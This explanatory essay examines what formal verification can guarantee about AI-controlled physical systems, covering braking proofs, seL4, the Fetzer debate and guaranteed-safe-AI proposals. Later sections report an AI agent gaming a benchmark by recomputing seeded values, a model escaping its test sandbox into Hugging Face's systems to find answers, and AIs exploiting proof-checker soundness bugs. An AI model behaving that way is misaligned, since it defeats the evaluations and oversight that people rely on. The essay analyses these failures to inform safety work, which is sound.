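# What formal verification can and cannot guarantee about AI-controlled systems in the physical world

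## What a formal proof about a machine says

Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to prove that a formal model of a system satisfies a formal specification. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have routinely checked chip designs this way since about 2000, and researchers have since verified operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. A test examines one run of a program, whereas a proof covers every run the model allows, even if there are infinitely many.

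Several AI researchers want to extend formal verification from software to the physical world. Under their proposals, a powerful AI system could fly a drone or run a laboratory machine only if a proof showed that the action was safe. Such machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls a physical process. Critics reply that a proof applies only to the mathematical description it starts from, and that nobody has a good enough description of roads, viruses or people. Judging between these views requires understanding what such a proof establishes.

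### Model, specification and checker

Results in formal verification have the general form "if assumptions A hold, program P satisfies requirement R". One example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. P is the kernel's binary code for two processor families. R is that this code does what an abstract specification describes and nothing more, and that no program can read or change data without permission. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, A includes the assumptions that the hardware works to specification and that nobody has tampered with it.

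*Pre-QED* (2026) describes a more modest case, the verification of open-source libraries together with the small test programs that call them. Here R means that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed assertions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a 65 MB file or any use of the library that the test program never makes.

A formal proof is a sequence of steps, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or a consequence of earlier steps under a fixed rule. It may be far too long for anyone to read, so a program called a proof checker checks it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The software that helps to find a proof can be complex and even faulty, because a carefully written program called the kernel checks the proof and should reject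 an invalid result.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) says that every proof about a real artifact has one, and that it is the main threat to the result's validity. For the libraries in *Pre-QED*, the trusted base has three parts. The theorem statement must capture what people mean by correct behaviour. The model of the environment must match real processors and the real Linux operating system. The checker must be sound, and so must the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on.

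The checker can fail, though it is usually the least of these worries, and the seL4 developers tell doubters to look at the other assumptions first. On 25 July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), a computer-security site, both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted it. The kernel had a fault, and Lean (2026) released a repair three days later, warning that a malicious program could have used the fault to get a proof of any statement, true or false. Nanoda had a different fault that the same proof could exploit. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, expects more such exploits, since "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The release notes describe a deliberate trick rather than an honest mistake, so the episode casts little doubt on most existing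 proofs. It matters much more if an untrusted AI system wrote the proof.

Even a perfect checker cannot establish that the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, Avigad and colleagues point out that if the operation a proof assistant labels "mul" is not multiplication, a flawless proof that mul x y equals mul y x establishes nothing about multiplication. The difference between the written specification and what people want is called the requirement gap, and *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) argues that mathematics cannot close it. Serious specifications also take effort to read. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP* that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to lecture on it.

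### A car that has to stop

A theorem about braking is small enough to prove by hand. A car is driving in a straight line at speed v when a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance d. The formal model assumes that the car begins to brake after at most t seconds and does not speed up in the meantime. It also assumes that, from then on, the car loses speed at a rate of at least b until it stands still. The specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle. The theorem is that the car meets the specification whenever d is greater than

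vt + v²/(2b).

The first term is easy, since a car at speed v covers at most vt during the reaction time. For the braking phase, let x be the distance covered so far and u the current speed, and consider the quantity

S = x + u²/(2b).

This is the point at which the car would come to rest if it braked at exactly b from now on. S changes at the rate u(1 + a/b), where a is the car's acceleration. By assumption a is −b or lower, so the rate is never positive and S never grows. When braking began, S was at most vt + v²/(2b), which is less than d. S therefore stays below d, and so does x, because x is never larger than S.

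The condition "S is less than d" is an invariant, meaning that once true, it stays true however the modelled system evolves. The theorem above is simple but fairly representative of real work in the field. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies published distance rules for self-driving cars, uses a similar invariant for two cars heading towards each other, that one car's stopping point stays short of the other's. It also finds that any gap shorter than the required distance can end in a collision. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) arrives at the same stopping distance for a smoother braking law.

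With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), t = 0.5 s and b = 8 m/s², the car travels 10 m before the brakes act and 25 m while braking, 35 m in all. On a wet road with b = 4 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 50 m and the total is 60 m. If the software uses the dry-road distance on the wet road, it begins to react 35 m from the obstacle, and 25 m remain when the brakes act. The car then hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 25), or about 14 m/s (51 km/h), with half of its original kinetic energy.

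The accident does not refute the theorem, which covers only cars that brake at 8 m/s² or more. This car did not, so the formal model did not match the road. The difference between a formal model and the conditions in which a system runs is called the model gap.

Friction between tyre and road limits how hard a car can brake. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) cites friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.4 to 0.5 for wet. Multiplied by gravitational acceleration, these give maximum decelerations of about 6.9 to 7.8 m/s² and 3.9 to 4.9 m/s². By these figures, the assumed 8 m/s² is slightly optimistic even in good weather, and at the low end of the dry range the car would still be moving at about 7.5 m/s when it reached the obstacle. *Analysis and Evaluation of Real-time and Safety Characteristics of IEEE 802.11p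 protocol* (2016), however, uses 9 m/s² for dry roads. The right value has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the stopping formula.

The model can have the wrong form as well as wrong numbers. *OSC2Runner* (2026) reports a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a car braked from 80 km/h on wet asphalt. Its deceleration peaked at 3.5 m/s². Constant braking at that rate would give a braking distance of 70.5 m, but the simulated car needed 125.4 m, which is equivalent to constant braking at about 2 m/s². The theorem assumes a deceleration of at least b throughout the stop, so if b is set to the peak value, the car meets that assumption only for an instant. The distance was measured from the brake command, so part of the excess may come from the time the brakes take to build up force, a delay that real cars also have. A designer can allow for all this by proving the rule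 for the weakest braking that any expected road permits, but this requires much longer gaps, and that braking figure also has to come from outside the proof.

### Four claims that sound alike

People make at least four different claims about a car like this one, and calling them all "guarantees" tends to obscure the differences. The table gives each claim for the stop from 20 m/s, with made-up figures in the last two rows.

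| Kind of claim | The braking car | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional guarantee | If the car reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² or more, it stops within 35 m. | The proof and its checker |
| Strong guarantee | This car will never hit a stationary obstacle. | The proof, plus the truth of every assumption on every road the car will ever use |
| Proved probability bound | If those conditions hold in at least 999 of 1,000 emergencies, the car stops within 35 m with probability at least 0.999. | The proof, plus the truth of the probability that went into it |
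| Estimate from experience | In 10,000 test stops the car overran 35 m four times, so the failure rate is probably near 1 in 2,500. | A likeness between the tests and later use |

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish deductive claims, which follow from axioms and concern a model, from inductive claims, which rest on observation and concern the world. They argue that a proof alone establishes nothing about a deployed system, because any claim that the real machine is secure is inductive, even when a proof supports it. Testing also depends on an unstated assumption. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, gives assurance only if the program in service never enters a state that the tests missed. They think any non-trivial program will almost certainly enter such a state. They still see value in proofs, because a proof lets an evaluator stop worrying about large parts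 of the code and concentrate on the assumptions.

A conditional guarantee is easily mistaken for a stronger one when its condition is left out. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes an automatic braking system with a proof that a car starting at a safe distance will never hit the vehicle in front from behind, assuming that vehicle brakes no harder than a stated maximum. Without the assumption, the sentence would claim that the car is safe however hard the vehicle in front brakes. The same thing happened to the seL4 kernel on a larger scale. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned the kernel alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's question-and-answer page explained why the proofs guarantee no such thing.

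A proved bound on the probability of failure is only as reliable as the probabilities it assumes, even though a small number can seem more realistic than a flat "never". The cryptographic system that Avigad and colleagues verified lets one party convince another that a computation ran correctly, and part of the check depends on a randomly chosen number. They proved that only a small set of choices could let an incorrect result pass, which makes the probability of error negligible. This bound is strong because the system's designers also specified how the number is chosen. Nobody controls how often roads are wet, so a bound on the probability of a crash has to use estimates from weather records, tests or judgement.

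### The proposals and the objections

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call for much more than proofs about code. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, and they argue that even AGI cannot do what is provably impossible. People would write the specification with AI help, and AI systems would then write both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Nobody would have to trust or understand the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a formal proof language, takes about 300 lines of Python. The Lean fault shows that people still need grounds for trusting the checker, but 300 lines are few enough for many people to read.

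The physical half of the plan depends on "provably compliant hardware", which would run only "proof-carrying code", meaning code that comes with a formal proof of its own compliance. The paper applies this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesize the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. Design software would produce only what is provably safe for humans, DNA synthesizers would not operate without a proof of safety, and drone controllers would not permit a flight without one. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from the same year, Tegmark (2023) describes the aim as "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", which is a strong guarantee in the table's sense.

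Tegmark and Omohundro base their demand for proof on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They argue that, since computers have finitely many states, if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find that way. This argument is persuasive for a digital machine with a complete description, but weaker for a machine in a room, because the axioms describe the room only in part. A missing proof may then just mean that the axioms are too incomplete to settle the question. The wet road example shows the opposite problem, since the proof exists and the car crashes anyway.

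The two authors acknowledge that the tools are not ready. The open problems they list include bounding the error when a computation represents a physical device, and building sensors whose readings can be trusted with extremely high confidence. They also doubt that neural networks are well suited to verification, and expect the programs that are eventually run to be ordinary code that AI either writes directly or extracts from trained networks.

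In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and a larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro described a broader family of designs called guaranteed safe AI. A programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up much the same idea. In these designs, an AI system's outputs are used only with a proof of safety. Each design has three components. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Each component comes in grades. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators, to models proved consistent with the basic laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read, and only verifiers near the top of the scale count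 as giving a guarantee.

"Relative to the world model" makes this a conditional guarantee or a probability bound, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. They also show how to account for doubt about the model. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, the bound for an hour, or 36,000 steps, is about 96.5 per cent. That would be poor for a car, and the figure depends on an estimate of ε. Partly for this reason, the design adds run-time monitors, which check during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold, and a backup controller that can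 bring the machine to a safe state when they do not.

How ambitious a proof is depends on its specification. One of the group's nearer-term examples is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences might be enough to specify this. Another example is an AI system that keeps the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence below a set bound, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Failing to achieve the second would be little evidence that the first is impossible.

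In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that these hopes face five limitations. Formal verification will not provide strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world, but at best guarantees about rough approximations of it over short periods. It will provide no strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model formally, which in his view include most or all of the gravest. The models also need detailed data on initial conditions, which will not be available for most threats in the near term. AI will not be a major help until it is well beyond human level, if it ever is. Finally, any proof about a deployed machine will need intensive, continuous physical inspection alongside it.

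## Whether a proof can show that its model fits the world

The first of Dickson's limitations, that proofs cover only approximations of the world, is much older than the debate about AI. Computer scientists and philosophers argued over it in the 1980s. One of their examples was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on the United States. It took 15 to 20 minutes to find out that the radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon.

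Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof that the warning system was correct would have prevented this. Brian Cantwell Smith prepared the paper for an international congress of physicians against nuclear war. His larger question was whether people could sleep more easily if someone proved the programs for launching missiles on warning correct, and his answer was no. The argument behind that answer, which the philosopher James Fetzer put in a different form three years later, has three premises and a conclusion:

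1. A formal proof relates symbols to symbols. It shows that a specification follows from a formal model.
2. A machine is a physical object, and its behaviour depends on physical causes.
3. That the symbols describe the machine and its surroundings correctly is an empirical claim, which only observation can support.
4. Therefore no proof, by itself, establishes how the machine will behave.

For example, the braking proof is the same whether the road is wet or dry, so a driver can't learn from it which kind of road they are on.

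Much of the later dispute arose because people left out the words "by itself" from the conclusion. A proof combined with careful measurements might still justify high confidence in a machine.

### Smith's models and Fetzer's causes

Smith, quoted at length in Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), says that designers first form a model of the problem and then write a program in terms of that model. A proof can connect the program to the model, but Smith says that "we have no theory" of the link between the model and the world. Designers also leave things out of models on purpose. A computer that controls a hospital patient's drugs needs a model that includes the patient's weight, but it can safely omit the patient's taste in music. Omitting the moon from a model of the sky over Greenland is dangerous, because a warning program could fully meet its specification under that model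 and still raise a false alarm. Smith makes an exception for mathematics, because its subject matter already consists of abstract structures.

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that the idea of verifying programs depends on confusing two senses of the word "program". It can mean an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove things about, but in the sense that matters to users, a program is what causes a physical processor to behave in a particular way. He concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee how programs perform, "is not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer later distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract things, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive because it rests partly on experience.

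Fetzer's worry applies to any computer, even one that only adds numbers, because any chip can fail to behave as its description says. Smith's worry is mainly about what surrounds the computer, and it grows with how much of the world the program has to deal with. For an AI system that flies a drone, Smith's is probably the more serious.

### The replies of 1989

Ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to *Communications of the ACM*, the journal that had published it (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). Their main charge was that he had attacked a straw man, since no one in the field had claimed that proofs give an absolute guarantee about a program running on real hardware. With this charge they disputed none of the three premises and accepted the conclusion, but denied that it was new.

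The letter comes closer to the premises when it points out that researchers had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and even hardware. If a proof can cover hardware, then premise 2, that the machine is physical, might seem to be no obstacle. Fetzer replied that compilers and processors in use are physical systems, whose properties we can learn only from experience. On this view, the researchers had verified a description of the hardware. This seems right, and extending the proof down through more layers of description doesn't change it.

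The straw-man charge is harder to judge. Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, wrote that programming is an exact science in which all the consequences of executing a program can be found from its text by pure deduction. This sentence was the strongest evidence for Fetzer's reading. The logician Jon Barwise repeated it in analyzing the dispute, and a reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Dudley added that after a later and equally bold passage about computers as mathematical machines, Hoare had said of his own principles that "all the actual evidence is against them". Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the question, since "environment" can mean the room the computer stands in or a mathematical description of it. Fetzer's reading of the sentence was therefore a natural one, but Hoare did not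 hold that view without reservations.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist and one of the signatories, later wrote in a column for the same journal that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The blogger egdaylight, who quotes the column, lists it beside Smith's paper as making the same point.

Another letter, by William Bevier, Michael Smith (no relation to the argument's author) and William Young, did challenge premise 3, that the fit between symbols and machine is an empirical claim. Barwise (1989) reports in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that they conceded that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts. But they argued that once a model goes down to the level of individual gates, the remaining difference is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies that an AND gate has a useful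 mathematical model is denying that physics is possible. This is a good reply about gates, but the gap is small because engineers have enormous experience with them, so the reply relies on the kind of evidence that premise 3 requires. It also doesn't carry over to the moon, because the designers at Thule had no such experience to draw on.

John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the journal's editor asked to put the dispute in perspective, blamed both sides. They said that supporters of verification had oversold it, and that Fetzer had treated a proof as an explanation of why a program works, when it only gives a reason to believe that the program will work. In their view, nobody can ever prove that a program will execute correctly, and a proof of correctness shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible. They thus accepted Fetzer's whole argument and rejected only the inference from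 "not conclusive" to "not worth doing". In his answer to the protest letter, Fetzer said that he had never drawn that inference, and that his point was that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

### Barwise, and a later attack on the first premise

Barwise thought that both camps kept confusing a thing with a mathematical model of it, a mistake he named the Fallacy of Identification. It is natural to treat the two as the same while working on a proof, but the mathematician has to remember afterward that they differ. He described two ways of applying mathematics to the world. People can derive consequences from axioms that seem true of a subject, or they can build a model out of numbers or sets and prove theorems about it. Either way, the theorem holds of the world if the axioms are true or the model fits closely enough, and there is usually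 no way to prove that condition mathematically.

Barwise therefore accepted all three premises and the conclusion, but he denied that they count against computer programs in particular, because they hold equally for every use of mathematics, including predictions of where the planets will be. He thought the models used in program verification were better than average, because people build computers and understand how they work.

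He then distinguished program correctness from computer system correctness, which is the most important point in the exchange for AI. Program correctness means that a program carries out its intended algorithm on a given machine, while computer system correctness means that the machine does its intended job in the world, which also requires a reliable model of the surroundings and the users. He noted that many faults in finished programs come from situations nobody anticipated rather than from errors in the code. He expected modelling a computer or the solar system to be "a piece of cake" compared with modelling users, with their beliefs and desires. His defence of verification therefore covers the sort of proof that exists for seL4, but offers much less support for a proof about a drone over a city.

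Of the critics, only Ladkin, who worked on the safety of computer-controlled aircraft, challenged premise 1, that proofs relate symbols only to other symbols. Writing some years later, Ladkin rejected the idea that every system rests on a model in Smith's sense, a stand-in that resembles the real thing as a wind-tunnel model resembles an aeroplane. Ladkin argued that a specification is a set of sentences, and that sentences can be true of the world. The sentence "the jacket is red" is exactly true or exactly false, however much it omits about the buttons and pockets. Ladkin also borrowed an argument from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke, who was taken to hold that people perceive only ideas of objects. If designers could know the world only through models, they could not tell whether any model resembled it. Since they sometimes can tell, they must have some access to the world itself,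 and in those cases could describe it directly.

This may well be right about language, and it removes the more mysterious part of Smith's case, but it doesn't refute the rest of his argument. "The car slows by at least 8 m/s² throughout the stop" is about the car itself, not a model of it, and someone still has to measure the car to find out whether the sentence is true. Ladkin agreed that proofs don't apply to hardware, and that people may be unable to establish exactly whether a missile warning system or a drug dispenser does what they intended.

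He did offer a way to keep a specification true when hardware breaks. Suppose the program provably satisfies P as long as the hardware works. Then the whole system satisfies "either the hardware has failed or P". If P turns out false, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Similarly, the specification for the car becomes "either the road is slippery or the car stops within 35 m". That statement is provable and useful to an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't assure a passenger that the car will stop within 35 m.

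In *Fetzer*, a 2019 message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin gave a shorter refutation of the bare claim that program verification is impossible. Every program satisfies a specification that is logically always true, and the proof takes one step. This defeats the claim as worded because such a specification rules nothing out, but for the same reason, meeting it can't show that a machine is safe.

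### VIPER

While the letters were being exchanged, a real product raised the question of what buyers understood "proved" to mean. VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, was a microprocessor from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes it as a response to the fear of unnoticed faults in chips, which are too complex to test exhaustively. VIPER's developers set out to provide a formal specification of how the processor should behave and an accompanying mathematical proof. A businessman invested much of his limited capital in VIPER-related technology licensed from the Ministry.

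Several levels of description lie between a specification like VIPER's and the silicon. Below the specification is a block model, which treats the chip as a set of connected units such as registers and an arithmetic unit. Below that is the layout of individual gates. A proof can connect any two of these levels, and a buyer can't tell which two from the phrase "proved correct". Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher who worked on the verification, gave the exact level in the title of one of her reports, *Correctness Properties of the Viper Block Model: The Second Level*, but advertisements seldom specify it.

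The licensee, Charter Technologies, later sued the Ministry, alleging that it had overstated how far the proof went. The company went out of business before a court could rule on what "proof" means in a contract. The complaint concerned a gap that more mathematics could have closed, by extending the proof down to the logic gates. Even that proof would have covered only the chip's design, not the manufactured chip, so a buyer who took "proved" to mean that the delivered part could not fail would still have been wrong.

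Both sides of the dispute cited Cohn's work with approval. Ardis and colleagues recommended her VIPER report as a current technical reference on what verification could do. Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper on the notion of proof in hardware as sensitive to the issues he had raised, though he was surprised that she was among the Cambridge researchers who rejected his analysis. The researchers who did the proofs seem to have understood the proofs' limits well enough, but the VIPER affair suggests that their customers did not. This supports Fetzer's warning about false beliefs, even though the letter from Ardis and colleagues was probably right about the experts.

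### The two gaps and the regress

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the old argument to software that AI agents write. An agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, under a model of the conditions in which the program will run. Besides the requirement gap and the model gap, the paper describes an evaluation gap, which exists when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the written requirements in some situation the model includes, typically because the tests missed it. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap completely but does nothing to close the other two, because it takes the written requirements and the model as given.

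Their main example is a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent asked to speed one up produced a version that was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The benchmark generated its values from a starting number, the seed, by a predictable rule. The agent's program kept the seed and recomputed each value when asked, instead of storing the values it was given. No one had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in, which was a requirement gap. There was also a model gap, because real values, unlike the benchmark's, follow no known rule. The two gaps needed separate fixes, and a machine-checked proof would have closed neither.

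In the 1980s argument, a designer might run into such gaps by bad luck. Krentsel and colleagues point out that an agent that revises its work thousands of times against a fixed evaluator is in effect searching for them. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the benchmark's solutions. The evaluators' model of the situation was wrong because they had assumed that the test environment was isolated.

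Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that a better model has permanently closed the model gap for a system in an open and changing world. To show that a model is complete, someone must show that nothing outside it matters. That is a claim about what the model omits, so reasoning inside the model cannot establish it. Adding what was omitted produces a larger model, which must then be shown to be complete in turn.

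Suppose the first model of a car has a single braking figure. After a crash on a wet road, the designer adds a variable for surface water and proves a new theorem with longer stopping distances. Then a car with overheated brakes hits something, so the designer adds brake temperature. All of these theorems are true, but none of them shows that the list of variables is now long enough, and no further theorem would. Real-world testing doesn't show this either, because many of the relevant conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try, and conditions keep changing after the tests end.

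The regress rules out certifying that a model is complete, but the gap between model and world can still shrink. The model with water in it is plainly better than the one without. Krentsel and colleagues likewise conclude that the aim should be to keep narrowing the gaps with evidence from use. They extend this to world models learned from data, which some designs for guaranteed safe AI would use. A learned model may fit the world better than one written by hand, but someone must still check it against reality.

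### An adder that closes the gap and reopens it

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception where both the intention and the relevant world have fixed limits. Their example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers between 0 and 255 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 256. For 200 and 100, the output is 44. There are only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs.

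A common design adds the numbers as people do on paper, one binary digit at a time from the right. At position i it takes the digits xᵢ and yᵢ and the carry cᵢ, and produces an output digit sᵢ and a new carry such that

xᵢ + yᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁.

The first carry is 0. Multiplying each equation by 2ⁱ and adding all eight cancels the intermediate carries and leaves x + y = s + 256c₈, where s is the output. The circuit discards c₈, so s is (x + y) mod 256, which completes the proof. A computer can also check the result by trying all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

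The question was posed so that this model leaves nothing out. The specification states the intention exactly, as a single equation, so there is no requirement gap. There is also no model gap, because the relevant world consists only of the input pairs and the rules of Boolean logic, in which every signal is exactly 0 or 1. That world contains no physical objects. The argument does not apply to the adder because premise 2 does not hold, since the proof covers a logical circuit and not a machine.

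A manufactured adder also needs time, because each carry has to wait for the one before it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each of eight positions takes 0.10 nanoseconds and the rest of the chip reads the output after 1 nanosecond. The result is ready in time, after 0.80 nanoseconds. If the chip gets hot and each position takes 0.13 nanoseconds, the result takes 1.04 nanoseconds and the chip reads the output too early. For 255 + 1, the correct output is 0, and the carry has to pass through all eight positions to produce it. If all carries started at 0, the highest digit is still 1 when the chip reads the output, so the chip gets 128. The arithmetic proof is still valid, because it doesn't cover time.

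A designer can add to the specification a requirement that the output be ready within 1 nanosecond, and add to the model a maximum delay for each position. The theorem is then that the adder meets its deadline if no position takes longer than 0.125 nanoseconds. Engineers need measurements to find out whether a chip stays within that limit at 90 °C, when it comes from the edge of the silicon wafer and its supply voltage is slightly low. Krentsel and colleagues write that timing, power consumption, temperature tolerance and behaviour under faults each need their own additions to the requirements and the model, and that each addition can have its own gaps.

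### Whether it helps that a proof exists

Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, replies to the sceptics that if a system guarantees a property, there is a formal proof that it does. This seems to avoid their objections. His argument rests on the completeness theorem, which he and Tegmark use in *Provably safe systems*. If a set T of true first-order statements about a machine and its surroundings leaves no possibility that the machine does harm, then the statement S, that it never does harm, can be proved from T. Anyone who says that a machine can have no safety proof is therefore saying that its safety isn't guaranteed.

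This is correct, but much depends on what "really guarantees" means. A car with bad brakes that never meets an obstacle is harmless in fact, though no description of its brakes and software implies that it will be. A proof would require T to include the history of every road the car used. But if T may include any truth, it can include S itself as a premise, and the proof is then one line long. So the mere existence of a proof from true premises shows only that S is true. A proof is useful when its premises are easier to check than its conclusion, and the completeness theorem does not ensure that such premises exist.

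Two identical cars each carry the same machine-checked proof that the car stops within 35 m under the stated conditions. Both are travelling at 20 m/s, one on a dry road where the conditions hold and the other on the wet road with half the braking. An obstacle appears 40 m ahead of each. The first car stops in time, but the second needs 60 m. Logicians call both arguments valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but only the first is sound, because its premises are also true. In his answer to the protest letter, Fetzer complained that its signatories had missed this distinction. Someone who can read the proof but can't see the road can't tell which car's argument is sound.

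That person does learn something, since anyone who is 98 per cent sure that the proof's assumptions about the road and the brakes all hold can be at least 98 per cent sure that the car will stop. But that confidence in the assumptions has to come from somewhere other than the proof, and knowing that a proof exists, perhaps from premises no one has written down, doesn't raise it.

Omohundro's reply does refute the claim that physical safety is inherently impossible to prove by logic, but Smith and Fetzer made a weaker claim than that. The reply also has a practical use. If engineers are convinced that a machine is safe but can't find a proof, they are probably relying on a fact they haven't stated, and trying to write the proof is a good way to discover it. For a DNA synthesizer, the fact might be that no sequence it accepts can start an epidemic. The proof is short if the engineers assume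 this, but they still have to find out whether the assumption is true.

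## What happens when proved software runs on a real machine

Engineers can often prove an assumption that another proof relies on. If the proof about a car's braking program assumes a correct compiler, someone can verify the compiler, though that proof will assume something about the processor. Engineers can repeat this for several layers, but not for the physical brakes. Since 2009, people looking for faults in proved software have found almost none in the proved parts and many more where those parts meet something unproved.

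### From the braking rule to the brakes

Suppose the stopping rule runs as a program on the car's computer, which also plays music. The table shows what a proof can establish at each layer and which assumptions it relies on.

| Layer | What a proof can show | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A car that follows the rule stops short of the obstacle. | The program follows the rule. |
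| Source code | The program follows the rule. | The compiler preserves the program's meaning. |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says. | The processor executes each instruction as its manual describes. |
| Operating system | The music player cannot change the braking program's data. | The processor enforces the limits on who may use which memory. |
| Processor | The circuit design carries out the instructions in the manual. | The manufactured chip matches the design and stays within its limits of heat and voltage. |
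| Memory | The design returns the value that a program last wrote. | The memory cells hold their contents in the meantime. |
| Sensors and actuators | If the distance reading and the braking force are within stated limits, the rule applies. | The radar is in adjustment, the brakes are not worn and the road has grip. |

Proofs cannot extend below the bottom row, so somebody has to take measurements there. In the rows above, a chain of proofs works only if both sides of each boundary between layers describe it in the same way. If each of the six boundaries has a 1 per cent chance of a mismatch, the chance of at least one mismatch can be as high as 6 per cent.

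### The seL4 kernel's own list

The seL4 microkernel sits at the operating-system layer. The seL4 project publishes a list of what the proof about its C code assumes:

- The kernel's assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to the hardware.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel correctly and puts it into a consistent initial state.
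- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and its store of recent address translations, so that neither affects what the kernel does.
- Other devices do not access memory directly, or those that do behave properly.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

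The developers write that they know the assumption about channels is false. Their confidentiality proof covers leaks through data that the kernel stores, but not leaks through timing, where one program learns something from how long an operation takes. The theorem is still valid, but its guarantee depends on that assumption, so it does not show that secrets cannot leak on a real machine.

Direct memory access is probably the more pressing worry for a machine with many sensors. A car's camera may well write its images to memory without going through the processor. If the device driver gives the camera a wrong address, an image can overwrite the kernel. Ordinary drivers cannot break the kernel's security, but someone has to verify the drivers for devices that write directly to memory before the theorem applies to the car.

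The proof checker also doesn't fully check how the proof handles virtual memory, in which the hardware translates the addresses that programs use into physical ones. The kernel's own reads and writes go through this translation. The developers worked out which conditions keep it from causing problems and proved that the kernel meets them, but nothing ensures that they found every condition. As they write, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

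The kernel's proof used to assume that the compiler was correct. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the binary code does the same as the C code, so a compiler bug that changed the kernel's behaviour should make the tool's proof fail. It is also hard to leave a C function out by accident. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the developers list the kernel's entry points once by hand, and the proof fails unless everything they call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. Hardware has no such check, because no tool can read in a list of everything a chip might do.

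The kernel's record fits the list well. seL4 reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about compilers and hardware. These are the project's own figures, but the code is public, and an outsider who found a counterexample would have good reason to publish it. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check that the specification describes what they intended.

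*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme she directs, reports that the seL4 kernel and other verified components also withstood a sustained effort to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter. The attacks were part of HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA.

### Random programs against compilers

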